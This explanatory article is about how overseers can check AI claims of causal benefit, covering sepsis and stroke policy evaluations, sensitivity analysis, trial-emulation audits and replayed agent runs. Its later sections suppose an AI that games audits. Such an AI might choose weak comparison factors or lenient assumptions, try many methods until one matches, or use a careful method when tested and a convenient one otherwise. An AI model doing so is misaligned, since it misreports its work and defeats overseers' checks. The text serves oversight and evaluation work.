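The AI Clinician paper also reported that patients died least often when their doses matched the AI's recommendations. This was weak evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for useless policies five months earlier, in data from the same hospital. Three of the AI Clinician paper's five authors had also co-written the Gottesman paper.

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in the published results, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the clinicians in most of the developers' 500 versions of the model. The paper attributes this to the evaluation method, importance sampling, which gives almost no weight to patients whom clinicians treated differently from the AI. If the AI departs from normal practice in the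 hardest cases, the deaths in those cases count against the clinicians but not against the AI.

They also objected to the way the system summarised each four hours of data. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a drug and return to normal within that time. The summary may then show that a patient with normal blood pressure received the drug, which makes the doctor's reason for giving it a hidden factor even though the hospital recorded it.

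Jeter and colleagues then rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Of these patients, 40% died, while the estimated death rate under the best AI policy was only about 30%. But for one patient they examined in detail, the policy recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They said that the rebuilt system used different patients and a different model, and that one patient's chart proves nothing. They agreed that the no-drug policy scored well because only the healthiest patients go without drugs. But they argued that the AI Clinician can't be benefiting from the same bias, because it recommends blood-pressure drugs more often than clinicians give them.

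That is a fair answer to the charge that the AI scores well by leaving people untreated. It doesn't exclude other differences between the patients who happened to get the AI's doses and those who didn't. The reply offers two further reassurances, and neither tests for hidden factors:

- In 513 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians had chosen the AI's recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is adequate for a single decision, but if clinicians agree with the AI 5% of the time at each step, only one patient in 8,000 matches it for three steps in a row.
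- When the developers simulated the clinicians' own policy, the model predicted 22.47% mortality, and the true figure was 22.5%. A model fitted to confounded records would pass this test too. It can reproduce what happened under the doses clinicians gave and still be wrong about other doses.

The developers also said that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients, and that it needed prospective testing first.

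In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments with a public sepsis dataset and called for a reassessment of this whole approach to learning treatment policies. They cited inconsistent evaluation metrics and a lack of simple baselines. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag in which a sepsis policy learned from limited records did poorly when they ran it in the simulator that had produced those records.

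In 2018 the developers planned to trial the AI Clinician in British hospitals, according to *AI Clinician can aid doctors in treating sepsis patients*. Some of the experiments since then have tested doctors' decisions instead of patients' outcomes. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect prescribing. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared how often critical care physicians chose the best treatment with how often they would have done so by always following the AI's advice. Such experiments can't show whether the advice saves lives. A review from May 2026, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, still advises treating most results from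 such models as hypotheses. It says the models assume that no confounding factor is missing from the records, "which is rarely true".

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Since nobody can show that there are no hidden factors, analysts ask how strong one would have to be to change the conclusion. The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, answers this with a single number. It starts from the risk ratio, RR, which is the higher death rate divided by the lower one:

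E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

Under usual care, 77% of the ward's 1,000 patients survived and 230 died. Of those who died, 20 were among the 100 treated patients, so the other 210 were among the 900 untreated. The death rate was therefore 20% with treatment and 23.3% without it.

RR = 23.3 / 20 = 1.17

E = 1.17 + √(1.17 × 0.17) = 1.6

A hidden factor could explain the whole difference in death rates if it were linked to both treatment and death by a ratio of at least 1.6. If one link is weaker than that, the other must be stronger. For example, suppose the treatment does nothing, and frail patients die three times as often as others (35% compared with 11.7%). If half of the untreated patients are frail but only 36% of the treated ones are, the death rates will be 23.3% and 20%. Frailty is then 1.4 times as common among the untreated. Clinicians could easily produce that gap by choosing to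 treat patients who look strong.

Whether 1.6 is reassuring depends on what else is known about the ward. In the version of the example with two age groups, patients over 75 made up 53% of the untreated but 20% of the treated, a ratio of 2.7. Older treated patients died four times as often as younger treated patients. A hidden factor much weaker than age could therefore account for the AI's entire gain.

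The E-value of 1.6 is also calculated as if the two death rates were exact. With only 100 treated patients, the difference could be due to chance, so analysts would also report an E-value of 1 for the edge of the confidence interval, which means no hidden factor is needed to explain the result.

### The stroke registry

A study published in August 2026 shows how a large E-value can mislead. Rhee used a Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients to train policies for prescribing drugs that prevent clots, with or without a statin. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a change in national guidelines in 2018. The AI chose among six treatments in the acute phase and again at discharge. The outcome was disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

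Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithm using the same outcome score, and none showed an improvement over the physicians. One did worse than them. Rhee also tried 14 ways of scoring outcomes. The most important comparisons used one algorithm, conservative Q-learning, which penalises high estimates for actions that are rare in the records. Rhee estimated the gains by fitted Q-evaluation:

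| Outcome score | Gain over physicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| The same, with a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Disability, with baseline severity removed | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Disability with baseline severity removed, plus the unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
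| Disability and penalty, both with baseline severity removed | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |

Correcting for baseline severity reduced the gain from +0.0101 (p = 0.0002) to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Before the correction, the p-value and an E-value of 18.37 looked like strong evidence. Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability from what was known at admission, leaving out treatment, then subtracted the prediction from the outcome and made the same correction to the deterioration penalty.

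In a sound analysis, this subtraction should not change the gap between the AI's policy and the physicians' policy. Both are evaluated on the same patients, so subtracting each patient's predicted disability changes both averages by the same amount. If the gap shrinks, some of the difference in severity was probably counted as an effect of treatment. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding because the bias enters through the outcome score, which learning algorithms use as their reward.

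The comparison has two limitations. Rhee trained a separate policy for each score, and only the original score gave extra weight to deaths and very good recoveries. A second comparison, in 35,744 patients, avoids the extra weights by using only disability after one year. There the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004, which supports Rhee's explanation.

Rhee gives one reason why the E-value didn't reveal the problem. An E-value measures how strong a factor missing from the analysis would have to be to explain away the estimated gain. The registry recorded severity and the AI had access to it, but severity still affected the result through the outcome score. The E-value takes the estimated gain as given, so it can't detect a mistake in how the analysis used recorded factors.

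Another problem is that Rhee's E-value depends on how precisely the gain was measured, so even a tiny gain can produce a huge E-value. An E-value needs a risk ratio, but Rhee had a difference between two average scores. Rhee converted it by dividing the gain by its standard error and taking the exponential, which gave a risk ratio of about 9.4. The gain of +0.0101 is equivalent to about 0.06 points on the seven-level disability scale. The usual conversion divides the effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, here 1.7 points, and would give an E-value of roughly 1.2. Rhee acknowledges that the paper's conversion is non-standard and probably too generous, and shows that a less cautious standard error would have raised the E-value to 302.

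The p-values may also be too small, because the test treats its 15 estimates as independent even though they all come from the same patients, split into five parts three times.

Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning support the same conclusion. In one, the apparent benefit of statins fell by 75% once Rhee removed baseline severity, and by 90% among patients who had a realistic chance of either treatment. The other looked directly at repeat strokes caused by a blocked artery and found no significant reduction from any of the treatments it compared.

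Rhee, the study's only author, works for a medical AI company and used a single registry. The patients came from 20 large Korean hospitals that already followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement. Rhee tested the severity correction on only one algorithm and estimates that the correction could have removed up to 27% of a real effect. Even after allowing for that, the gain in the three-month disability score would be about +0.0045, less than 3% of the smallest difference that matters to patients. The study shows that the apparent gain was not reliable, but not how often the same thing happens elsewhere. The check is easy enough to run that an overseer could request it whenever an AI's outcome score depends heavily on how ill patients were to begin with.

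### Turning one estimate into a range

An E-value says what it would take to overturn a result, but an overseer may prefer to see the range of results that a hidden factor could produce. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006, gives such a range. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning Under Unobserved Confounding*, write it as a limit on the odds of treatment:

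1/Γ ≤ (odds given the records) / (odds given the records and the hidden factor) ≤ Γ

If Γ (gamma) is 1, there is no hidden confounding. If Γ is 2, knowing the hidden factor could at most double or halve a patient's odds of treatment. On the ward, the calculation for Γ = 2 goes as follows:

1. Clinicians treat one patient in ten, so the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 9.
2. The true odds for any patient lie between 1 to 18 and 2 to 9, which means a chance of treatment between 5.3% and 18.2%.
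3. Each treated patient therefore stands for between 5.5 and 19 patients, where the original estimate used 10.
4. Survival is lowest if the 80 survivors count for 5.5 patients each and the 20 who died count for 19 each. That gives 440 survivors out of 820, or 54%.
5. Survival is highest if the weights are the other way round. That gives 1,520 survivors out of 1,630, or 93%.

The AI's estimate of 80% has become a range of 54% to 93%. The 77% figure for usual care doesn't need a range because the ward observed it directly.

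This range is wider than it needs to be. The ward had 1,000 patients, but the weights add up to 820 in the worst case and 1,630 in the best. If the weights must add up to 1,000, the 20 deaths count for at most 19 patients each, or 380 in all, which leaves 620 survivors. They count for at least 5.5 each, or 110 in all, which leaves 890. The sharp range is therefore 62% to 89%.

The sharp range is also easy to interpret. One in five treated patients died. If the 900 untreated patients had been treated, their death rate with Γ = 2 could have been anywhere from half to twice that, or 10% to 40%. Clinicians may find it easier to judge whether those death rates are plausible than to think about odds of treatment.

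Hess and colleagues give a formula for sharp bounds that works with any number of treatments. It finds the best and worst average outcome for each type of patient under each treatment, then averages these, weighted by how often the policy would choose each treatment. Kallus and Zhou's earlier method searched numerically for the worst case. Hess and colleagues say that this search can be unstable, because it uses the same kind of weights as importance sampling, and that its bounds are not sharp. They also extend their own method to bound the improvement over an existing policy such as standard care, since an AI's claim to have prevented harm is usually a claim about that improvement. If Γ = 2 on the ward, the true effect behind the AI's estimated three-point gain could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 12.

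### When there are several decisions

Hidden factors are more damaging when a policy makes a series of decisions, because the errors in the weights multiply. If a hidden factor could double or halve each weight, a patient's combined weight could be wrong by a factor of 32 after five decisions and more than 8,000 after 13, the average number of intervals in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data. Even an error of 1.1 times per decision grows to about 3.5 times over 13 decisions. When the weights can be so far off, the range of possible survival rates can stretch from almost zero to almost 100%.

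Namkoong and colleagues (2020) made the problem manageable by assuming that the hidden factor affects only one decision in the series. That might suit a ward where the admitting doctor sees something that never reaches the notes and everyone afterwards works from the notes, but it wouldn't suit one where doctors judge the patient's appearance on every round. Kallus and Zhou (2020) developed bounds for series of decisions with no fixed end. An overseer who receives a narrow range for a long series of decisions should ask which decisions the analysis allowed the hidden factor to affect.

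### Factors the AI is not allowed to use

Sometimes the records contain a factor that the AI won't have when it makes decisions. A hospital might keep a patient's income on file but bar the AI from using it, to prevent discrimination. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows that analysts make an avoidable mistake if they also drop the factor from the evaluation.

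In the version of the ward example with two age groups, suppose the AI may not use age. An analyst who deletes age from the records estimates survival at 80%, while one who keeps it and weights the two age groups separately gets 69%. The AI treats everyone in both cases, so its policy is the same. But the clinicians did use age, and the weights have to reflect how they made their decisions:

weight = (AI's probability of the action, given what the AI can see) / (clinicians' probability of the action, given everything recorded)

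Kim and colleagues combine these weights with an outcome model in a doubly robust estimate.

They also offer a way to measure how much worse the AI does without the factor. An analyst uses half of the records to train one policy with the factor and one without it, then uses the other half to estimate and compare the two policies' values. If the difference is greater than the cost of collecting the factor, the hospital should collect it. The method assumes that the records contain everything else that influenced both treatment and outcome. They tested it in simulations.

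An AI that analyses its own performance could easily make the mistake that Kim and colleagues describe, because the data it has available are the same data it uses to make decisions. The overseer should ask whether the evaluation used the full records or only the AI's inputs.

### Who should choose the strength of the hidden factor

No amount of data can reveal the true value of Γ, but Hess and colleagues say that analysts can choose one using knowledge of the field or rules of thumb based on the data. When an AI supplies the analysis, that choice can decide whether its claim passes. On the ward, if Γ is 1.1, the sharp range is 78% to 82%, so the AI's policy beats usual care even in the worst case. If Γ is 1.25, the range is 75.5% to 84%, and the policy might be worse than usual care. Few people could tell by intuition whether 1.1 or 1.25 is right.

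The AI should therefore let the overseer choose Γ and report the value at which its conclusion fails. On the ward, that value is about 1.17, before allowing for chance. This follows Zhao's advice that a credible study should state the conditions under which a policy remains acceptable. The overseer and the ward's clinicians can then discuss whether a hidden factor could plausibly change the odds of treatment by 17%, but they should settle on a value for Γ before they see the AI's figure.

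Recorded factors can guide the choice of Γ. Clinicians treated 4% of patients over 75, compared with 10% of all patients, so an analysis that left out age would need a Γ of about 2.7 to allow for it. If the clinicians think frailty influences their treatment decisions as much as age does, the range for survival is 50% to 91%. But an AI that picks the factor for comparison could choose one that barely matters. It could also remove only one of several factors that measure much the same thing, such as blood tests of kidney function. The remaining tests would make up for the missing one, and hidden factors would look weaker than they are. It is safer to have the clinicians choose the factor, and to remove related factors together.

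The overseer can also replace part of the guess with a measurement. For a few weeks, clinicians could record how strong each new patient looks before deciding on treatment. Suppose they record a quarter of patients as looking strong, and treat 25% of those and 5% of the others. The odds of treatment are then 1 to 3 for patients who look strong and 1 to 9 for patients overall, so analysts should use a Γ of at least 3 for the earlier records. At a Γ of 3, the range for survival is 44% to 92%, and those records can't support the AI's claim. The new records include how strong each patient looked, so analysts can adjust for it directly.

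## Checking the method against questions with known answers

Sensitivity analysis shows how far a hidden factor could move an estimate, but not whether one has done so. An overseer can look for evidence by applying the AI's method to questions with known answers. In such a causal audit, the AI uses records from outside a randomised trial to estimate an effect that the trial has already measured, and the overseer compares the two figures. The overseer trusts the method on a new question only if its earlier answers were close enough.

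On the hospital ward, the overseer might pick an older drug that raised survival by four percentage points in a trial. If the AI's method puts the gain at twelve points, it probably isn't adjusting properly for how clinicians choose which patients get the drug, and its three-point figure for the new treatment is doubtful too.

### Job training

The classic audit is Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of an American job-training programme. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes and reanalyses the study. The programme took people with very poor job prospects and randomly chose who would get up to 12 months of training. In LaLonde's samples, training raised later yearly earnings by $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys, as an analyst without a trial would have to do. Seven regression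 methods gave widely varying estimates, many of them large and negative.

Men in the trial had earned much less in 1975 than those in the two surveys, about $3,000 compared with $14,000 and $19,000. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba got much closer to the trial's result by comparing trainees only with similar survey members. They used a smaller group of men from the trial whose records included 1974 earnings. The effect measured in the trial for this group was $1,794.

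Imbens and Xu repeated this comparison with modern methods. Several methods came close to $1,794 with data from the Current Population Survey (CPS), but estimates with data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) ranged from $4 to $2,420. When Imbens and Xu kept only people with close counterparts in the PSID, the estimates agreed more closely but were all negative, while the trial's figure for the same kind of trainee was $306.

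They also ran a placebo test, which applies a method to an outcome that the treatment can't have affected. Training could not have changed 1975 earnings, because it had not yet begun, so the correct effect estimate was zero. The trial data gave roughly zero, but every method that used survey data gave a large negative effect, even with the CPS. The test had to leave 1975 earnings out of the adjustment. The main analysis included them, which may have removed the bias, but nobody could have known whether it had without the trial.

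Agreement on the average also hid large errors about particular kinds of trainee. Depending on a man's characteristics, estimates based on the trial ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817, while those based on the CPS ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. An AI could likewise pass an audit of average survival and still be badly wrong about patients over 75.

### Drug trials

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. Wang and Schneeweiss explain in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* that the researchers copied each trial's entry criteria, drugs and outcomes as closely as the claims allowed. The researchers registered each plan before comparing outcomes and balanced the groups on more than 100 characteristics. They chose trials that looked feasible to copy, so this was a favourable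 test.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closest copies | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the trial results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Agreed at least partly on statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

A correlation of 0.82 still allows large errors on a single question. Most of the results were hazard ratios, which divide the rate of an event on one drug by the rate on another. In about 95% of cases, the claims estimate would fall within a factor of 1.5 of the trial's. The ward AI estimates that its policy cuts deaths from 23% to 20%, a ratio of 0.87. If its method were no more accurate than the claims estimates, the true death rate under its policy could be from about 14% to 29%. This range is somewhat too wide, because the factor of 1.5 includes chance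 error in the trials.

Some misses came from comparing answers to different questions. In the IMPACT trial, patients with chronic lung disease had to stop their existing treatment when they joined, which can itself cause flare-ups. The new treatment did better than its comparator in the trial (ratio 0.85) but worse in the claims data (ratio 1.13). Other misses seem more likely to come from hidden confounding. For three trials of diabetes drugs against placebo, the researchers used patients on a much cheaper class of drug in place of the placebo group. They expected income, which is poorly recorded in claims data, to distort the results. All three claims estimates showed a benefit that the trials had not found.

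Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*, looked for patterns in 29 of the pairs. Three differences accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance:

- Treatment began in hospital, where claims don't record drug use.
- Patients had to stop an existing treatment on joining the trial.
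- The drug worked slowly, and patients in ordinary care stopped taking it too soon to show the effect.

Heyard and colleagues found these explanations after seeing the results, in a small and selected group of trials. A broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), covered 106 pairs and found a correlation of only 0.58 between emulation and trial results. The correlation rose to 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial most closely. Close copying seems to matter, but an AI could then explain away any wrong estimate by claiming that the trial addressed a different question. Clinicians should therefore rate how closely the records can copy each trial before the AI produces its estimate.

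### Advertising at Facebook

Even a large set of records may leave out the reasons for a decision. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, used 663 advertising experiments in which Facebook had withheld a campaign's ads from a random control group. They set the control groups aside and compared users who saw the ads with eligible users who did not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user and tried two methods. The first matched users who were equally likely to see an ad. The second, double machine learning, also modelled how likely each user was to respond.

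| Median increase attributed to the ads | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Even the better method's estimate of the median effect on purchases was almost five times the actual effect. Gordon and colleagues attribute the error more to the data than to the models. Facebook runs an automated auction each time it can show someone an ad, and it does not keep all the information that decides the winner. The methods did better when more users had not seen the ads, because good comparisons were easier to find.

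The ward AI could create the same problem if it chose treatments using information it never stored, because no later analysis could adjust for that information. To prevent this, the AI's log of each decision should include every input it used.

### Outcomes the action cannot affect

An overseer can use negative controls to run part of an audit without a trial. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that the treatment must not affect a negative-control outcome, and that this outcome must be subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. For example, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* cites researchers who checked whether flu vaccination appeared to prevent hospital stays for injuries. An apparent effect would probably mean that the vaccinated people were healthier or more careful to begin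 with.

For patients on the ward, falls in the year before admission would be a useful control, because treatment can't have affected them and frail patients fall more often. If treated patients had fallen less than untreated patients with similar records, clinicians were probably choosing stronger patients to treat. Hay fever would be a poor control, because it has little to do with frailty and could be equally common in both groups even if clinicians favored stronger patients.

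RCT-DUPLICATE shows the limits of such checks. Of its 35 control outcomes, which included some that the drugs were known to affect, 83% came out as expected. In five of the six failures, the main estimate still agreed well with the trial. The copies of IMPACT and two other trials passed their control checks, yet their estimates were among the furthest from the trial results. All three trials had made patients stop an existing treatment, and a negative control can't detect that a trial and its copy are making different comparisons.

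With many negative controls, analysts can measure the typical bias and allow for it. Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*, extended this idea from p-values to confidence intervals. In its simplest form, the calculation is

calibrated log ratio = (b − m) ± 1.96 × √(s² + t²)

where b is the logarithm of the estimated ratio and s is its standard error. The true ratio for every negative control is 1, so the average of their log estimates gives the typical bias, m. The spread that chance doesn't explain is t. More records make s smaller but leave t unchanged, so the interval never shrinks to a point.

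*Risk of aortic aneurysm and dissection following exposure to fluoroquinolones, common antibiotics, and febrile illness* provides real values for m and t. The study examined whether fluoroquinolone antibiotics cause bulges or tears in the aorta, and the researchers ran the same analysis on exposures they believed had no effect on it. The average ratio for these controls was 1.31 in one database, with a spread equivalent to a factor of about 1.24. The averages in the other two were 1.21 and 1.18. Suppose an analyst using the first database estimated a ratio of 1.6 for some drug, with an ordinary interval of 1.4 to 1.8. Calibration would reduce the estimate to 1.22 and widen the interval to 0.79 to 1.90, so bias alone might explain the apparent harm.

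Some analyses need almost no correction. In *Comparative safety and effectiveness of alendronate versus raloxifene in women with osteoporosis*, between 91% and 96% of the negative-control intervals included 1, close to the 95% expected without bias.

Calibration assumes that the bias in the question of interest resembles the bias in the controls. Analysts must also specify how the bias changes when a treatment has a real effect. To estimate that change, Schuemie and colleagues build artificial positive controls, for example by doubling the number of events in a negative control so that the true ratio becomes 2. It is simpler to assume that the bias stays the same, but OHDSI's *Empirical calibration of confidence intervals*, a software guide, warns that this assumption is wrong for methods that pull every estimate towards no effect.

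### Rejecting estimates that conflict with a trial

Sometimes a trial has studied the treatment in question, but only in some of the patient groups that might receive it. *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of carfilzomib for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A 2015 trial covered patients whose cancer had returned or resisted treatment. Until 2020, newly diagnosed patients had been studied only through observational records, and different analyses of the same records reached opposite conclusions.

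Their procedure uses the patients whom the trial and the records have in common:

1. Each candidate analysis estimates the effect in every group of patients, both inside and outside the trial's population.
2. For each group in the trial, the analyst divides the gap between the two estimates by its standard error, √(s₁² + s₂²), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates.
3. The analyst rejects any candidate with a gap too large to be chance.
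4. For groups outside the trial, the analyst reports a range wide enough to contain the confidence intervals of all the remaining candidates.

With enough data, this range is reliable if at least one candidate is right about every group. Hussain and colleagues tested the procedure on the Women's Health Initiative's records and trial of hormone therapy. They made biased copies of the records, then ran 1,184 tests in which they hid the trial's results for some groups of women and tried to recover them. The procedure kept the unaltered records 99% of the time. Its ranges averaged 8 percentage points wide and contained the trial's estimate in 45% of tests. Standard meta-analysis, which pools all the candidates, gave ranges 26 points wide that contained the estimate in only 3% of tests.

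A success rate of 45% is low for ranges meant to be right 95% of the time. The imprecision of the trial's own estimates for small groups is part of the reason. Even an ideal method that always identified the unaltered records succeeded only 44% of the time. The test shows that rejecting bad candidates helps, but doesn't show how often the final range contains the true effect.

An estimate can also pass because the trial is too small to reveal its error. Suppose a trial on the ward included 200 patients under 75 in each arm, and the ward's records included only 80 treated patients of that age. The trial's estimate and the AI's could then differ by about 11 points before the test rejected the AI's method, even though the gain the AI claims is only three points.

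Even a large trial doesn't check the AI's estimates for patients outside it. In the version of the ward example with two age groups, 87.5% of treated patients under 75 survived, and 50% of those over 75. Suppose a trial in younger patients confirms the first figure. Clinicians may have followed a protocol for younger patients but treated only the fittest of the older ones, so the 50% figure could be too high for older patients as a whole. If only 35% of them would survive when all were treated, overall survival under the AI's policy would be 61%, compared with the AI's estimate of 69%. The trial would not reveal this error because it included no older patients. An overseer who relies on the audit for older patients is assuming that clinicians choose whom to treat in much the same way at every age.

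No trial can supply a known answer for the fraction harmed, so these audits can check only claims about averages.

### Auditing analyses that an AI wrote

AI systems can now carry out the whole analysis. *Causal MAS* (2025), a survey of such systems, describes one called TrialGenie that uses health records to emulate trials. When an AI does the analysis, an audit has to cover its choice of method and its code as well as the method itself.

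*CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 100 synthetic datasets and compared the models' estimates with reference estimates from the same data. Of the 426 analyses by the original seven models that ran without error, 15.5% gave no usable estimate or one more than 50% away from the reference. That limit would accept anything from 1.5 to 4.5 points as a match for a three-point gain. With a stricter limit of 10%, the failure rate was 27.2%. The best model succeeded on 88 of the 100 datasets and the worst on 10.

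In a second test, nine models read about a real study and committed to a design before seeing any data. They then analysed a synthetic dataset built to match the study. They got both the estimate and its standard error right in 15.0% of attempts, or 51.5% when Zhang and colleagues gave them the reference design and detailed instructions for carrying it out. Because models often fail even with a sound design, an overseer needs to check what the code does as well as the plan. Agreement between AIs is weak evidence that an answer is right. In an early prototype, models from two companies both answered 5.075 when the reference answer was 1.428. The models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o, so current models may fail less often.

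*A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured system that Netflix uses. An AI runs standard, vetted code, and a second AI role, the critic, reviews the diagnostics. On 231 simulated datasets, the critic approved 192 estimates, which were more accurate than the 39 it rejected. On LaLonde's problem, the system's median error was 19% with the CPS and 52% with the PSID. The critic refused to certify the PSID result in 19 of 20 repetitions, as an overseer would want. The 19% error is less impressive than it looks, because Imbens and Xu found that this group of trainees is unusually easy to get right when combined with the CPS.

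### When the AI knows the test questions

LaLonde's $1,794 appears in so many papers that a language model could recite it from memory. Chou and colleagues therefore disguised the data by resampling people, renaming the columns and changing the trainees' earnings so that the true effect was different. Claude Sonnet 4.6's estimates from the disguised data moved by about 80 cents for every dollar the true effect changed and were almost never close to $1,794, so the model was evidently using the data. Written descriptions are harder to disguise. Zhang and colleagues removed the names of methods from summaries of real papers, but a check of 18 summaries found that more than half still revealed the reasoning or the results.

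An AI can also pass without having memorised anything, by trying many analyses and keeping one that matches. Suppose an audit uses five trials and a worthless method has a 50% chance of matching each. That method has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five, but an AI that tries 50 independent methods like it has about an 80% chance of finding at least one that does.

The usual safeguard is to hold some questions back until the AI has fixed its method. Trials that haven't yet reported are ideal, since nobody can know the answer. RCT-DUPLICATE estimated a ratio of 0.91 for one such trial, which later reported 0.98, and 1.35 for another, which reported 1.28. Evaluators can also split the negative controls, using half to calibrate the intervals and the other half to check that about 95% of the intervals contain 1.

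Held-back questions run out quickly. A method that is wrong one time in ten has a 35% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake, and the overseer would need 29 questions to bring that chance below 5%. Few wards will have 29 suitable trials. Synthetic datasets are easy to produce, but they contain only the biases that someone thought to build in. Developers also learn something about the questions from each failed audit, so the overseer can't keep using the same ones.

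The overseer's staff should run the fixed code themselves on both the test questions and the AI's own claim. Otherwise an AI that recognised the audit could use a careful method for the test and a more convenient one to defend its actions.

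## Simulators, digital twins and replayed agent runs

With a simulator, an overseer can try to answer the AI's own question by running the alternative, whereas an audit tests the AI's method on other questions. This works best when someone can reset the environment in which the AI acted. An engineer can often restore the files and databases that a software agent worked on, then let the agent continue from a different action. Nobody can return a patient to an earlier state, so the overseer has to use a model of the patient, and the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of that model.

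### Replaying an agent's run

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test whether one AI can find and correct another's mistake. Their agents do back-office work for a simulated online retailer, such as compensating customers for late deliveries or handling product recalls. A program checks the final state of the accounts, so nobody has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The test has four steps:

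1. An agent fails a task. A second AI, the diagnoser, reads the record of the run and proposes one replacement action at one step.
2. The software resets the retailer and repeats every earlier action, checking that each result matches the record exactly.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone from there, five times.
4. It also repeats the agent's original action at the same step and lets the agent continue from there another five times.

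The diagnoser's score is

causal repair = (success rate after the new action) − (success rate after the original action)

The subtraction matters because agents often succeed on a second attempt. Canale and Soulis chose runs in which the agent failed consistently, but when they restarted those runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded.

In one run, the agent had sent a customer a faulty email about a late delivery. Seven diagnosers rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one time out of five after the original email. Another diagnoser changed a refund from one step earlier. The agent never succeeded after that change, but it succeeded three times out of five when it repeated its original refund. An overseer might not have noticed from the diagnoser's explanation that this correction made things worse.

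Across 62 failed runs, 13 AI models scored between 32 and 51 points, and the differences were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step to change but came eighth at repairing the runs, so agreement about what went wrong is a poor substitute for testing the correction.

The same procedure can test a claim of prevented harm. If an AI blocks another agent's refund and says the customer would otherwise have been overpaid, the overseer can restore the accounts, let the refund go through and see how the run ends. The explicit baseline is then the refund followed by whatever the other agent does next.

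### Knowing when to step in

Canale and Soulis also asked five AI models to supervise runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could replace it, but only once per run. The supervisor didn't know whether the run would fail. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. The net score is the average gain over all 87 runs, minus five points for each intervention.

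| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

All five supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but many of the interventions didn't help. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the five, raised the success rate of the failing runs it stepped in on by about 48 percentage points. Counting each of those interventions as a prevented failure would give about twice the number it actually prevented.

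GPT-6.1 Sol was much better at explaining failures than at preventing them. It scored 30.6 when it intervened live and 45.2 when it diagnosed the same 62 runs afterwards. Its live interventions tended to come early, and 81% of them made the agent read something, such as a policy document. The agent could still make the same mistake after reading it. The three other models that did both tasks showed no clear gap between their two scores.

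False alarms did almost no damage here because the agent usually finished its task anyway. On a hospital ward, a false alarm could lead to unnecessary treatment and do far more harm. The results also come from one simulated business, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### Randomness between reruns

A language model's output is partly random, so an agent can behave differently each time it starts from the same point. Canale and Soulis kept a recorded success only if the agent succeeded again in at least four of five replays, and 24 of the 65 successes failed this check. A single success is therefore weak evidence of what the agent would usually have done.

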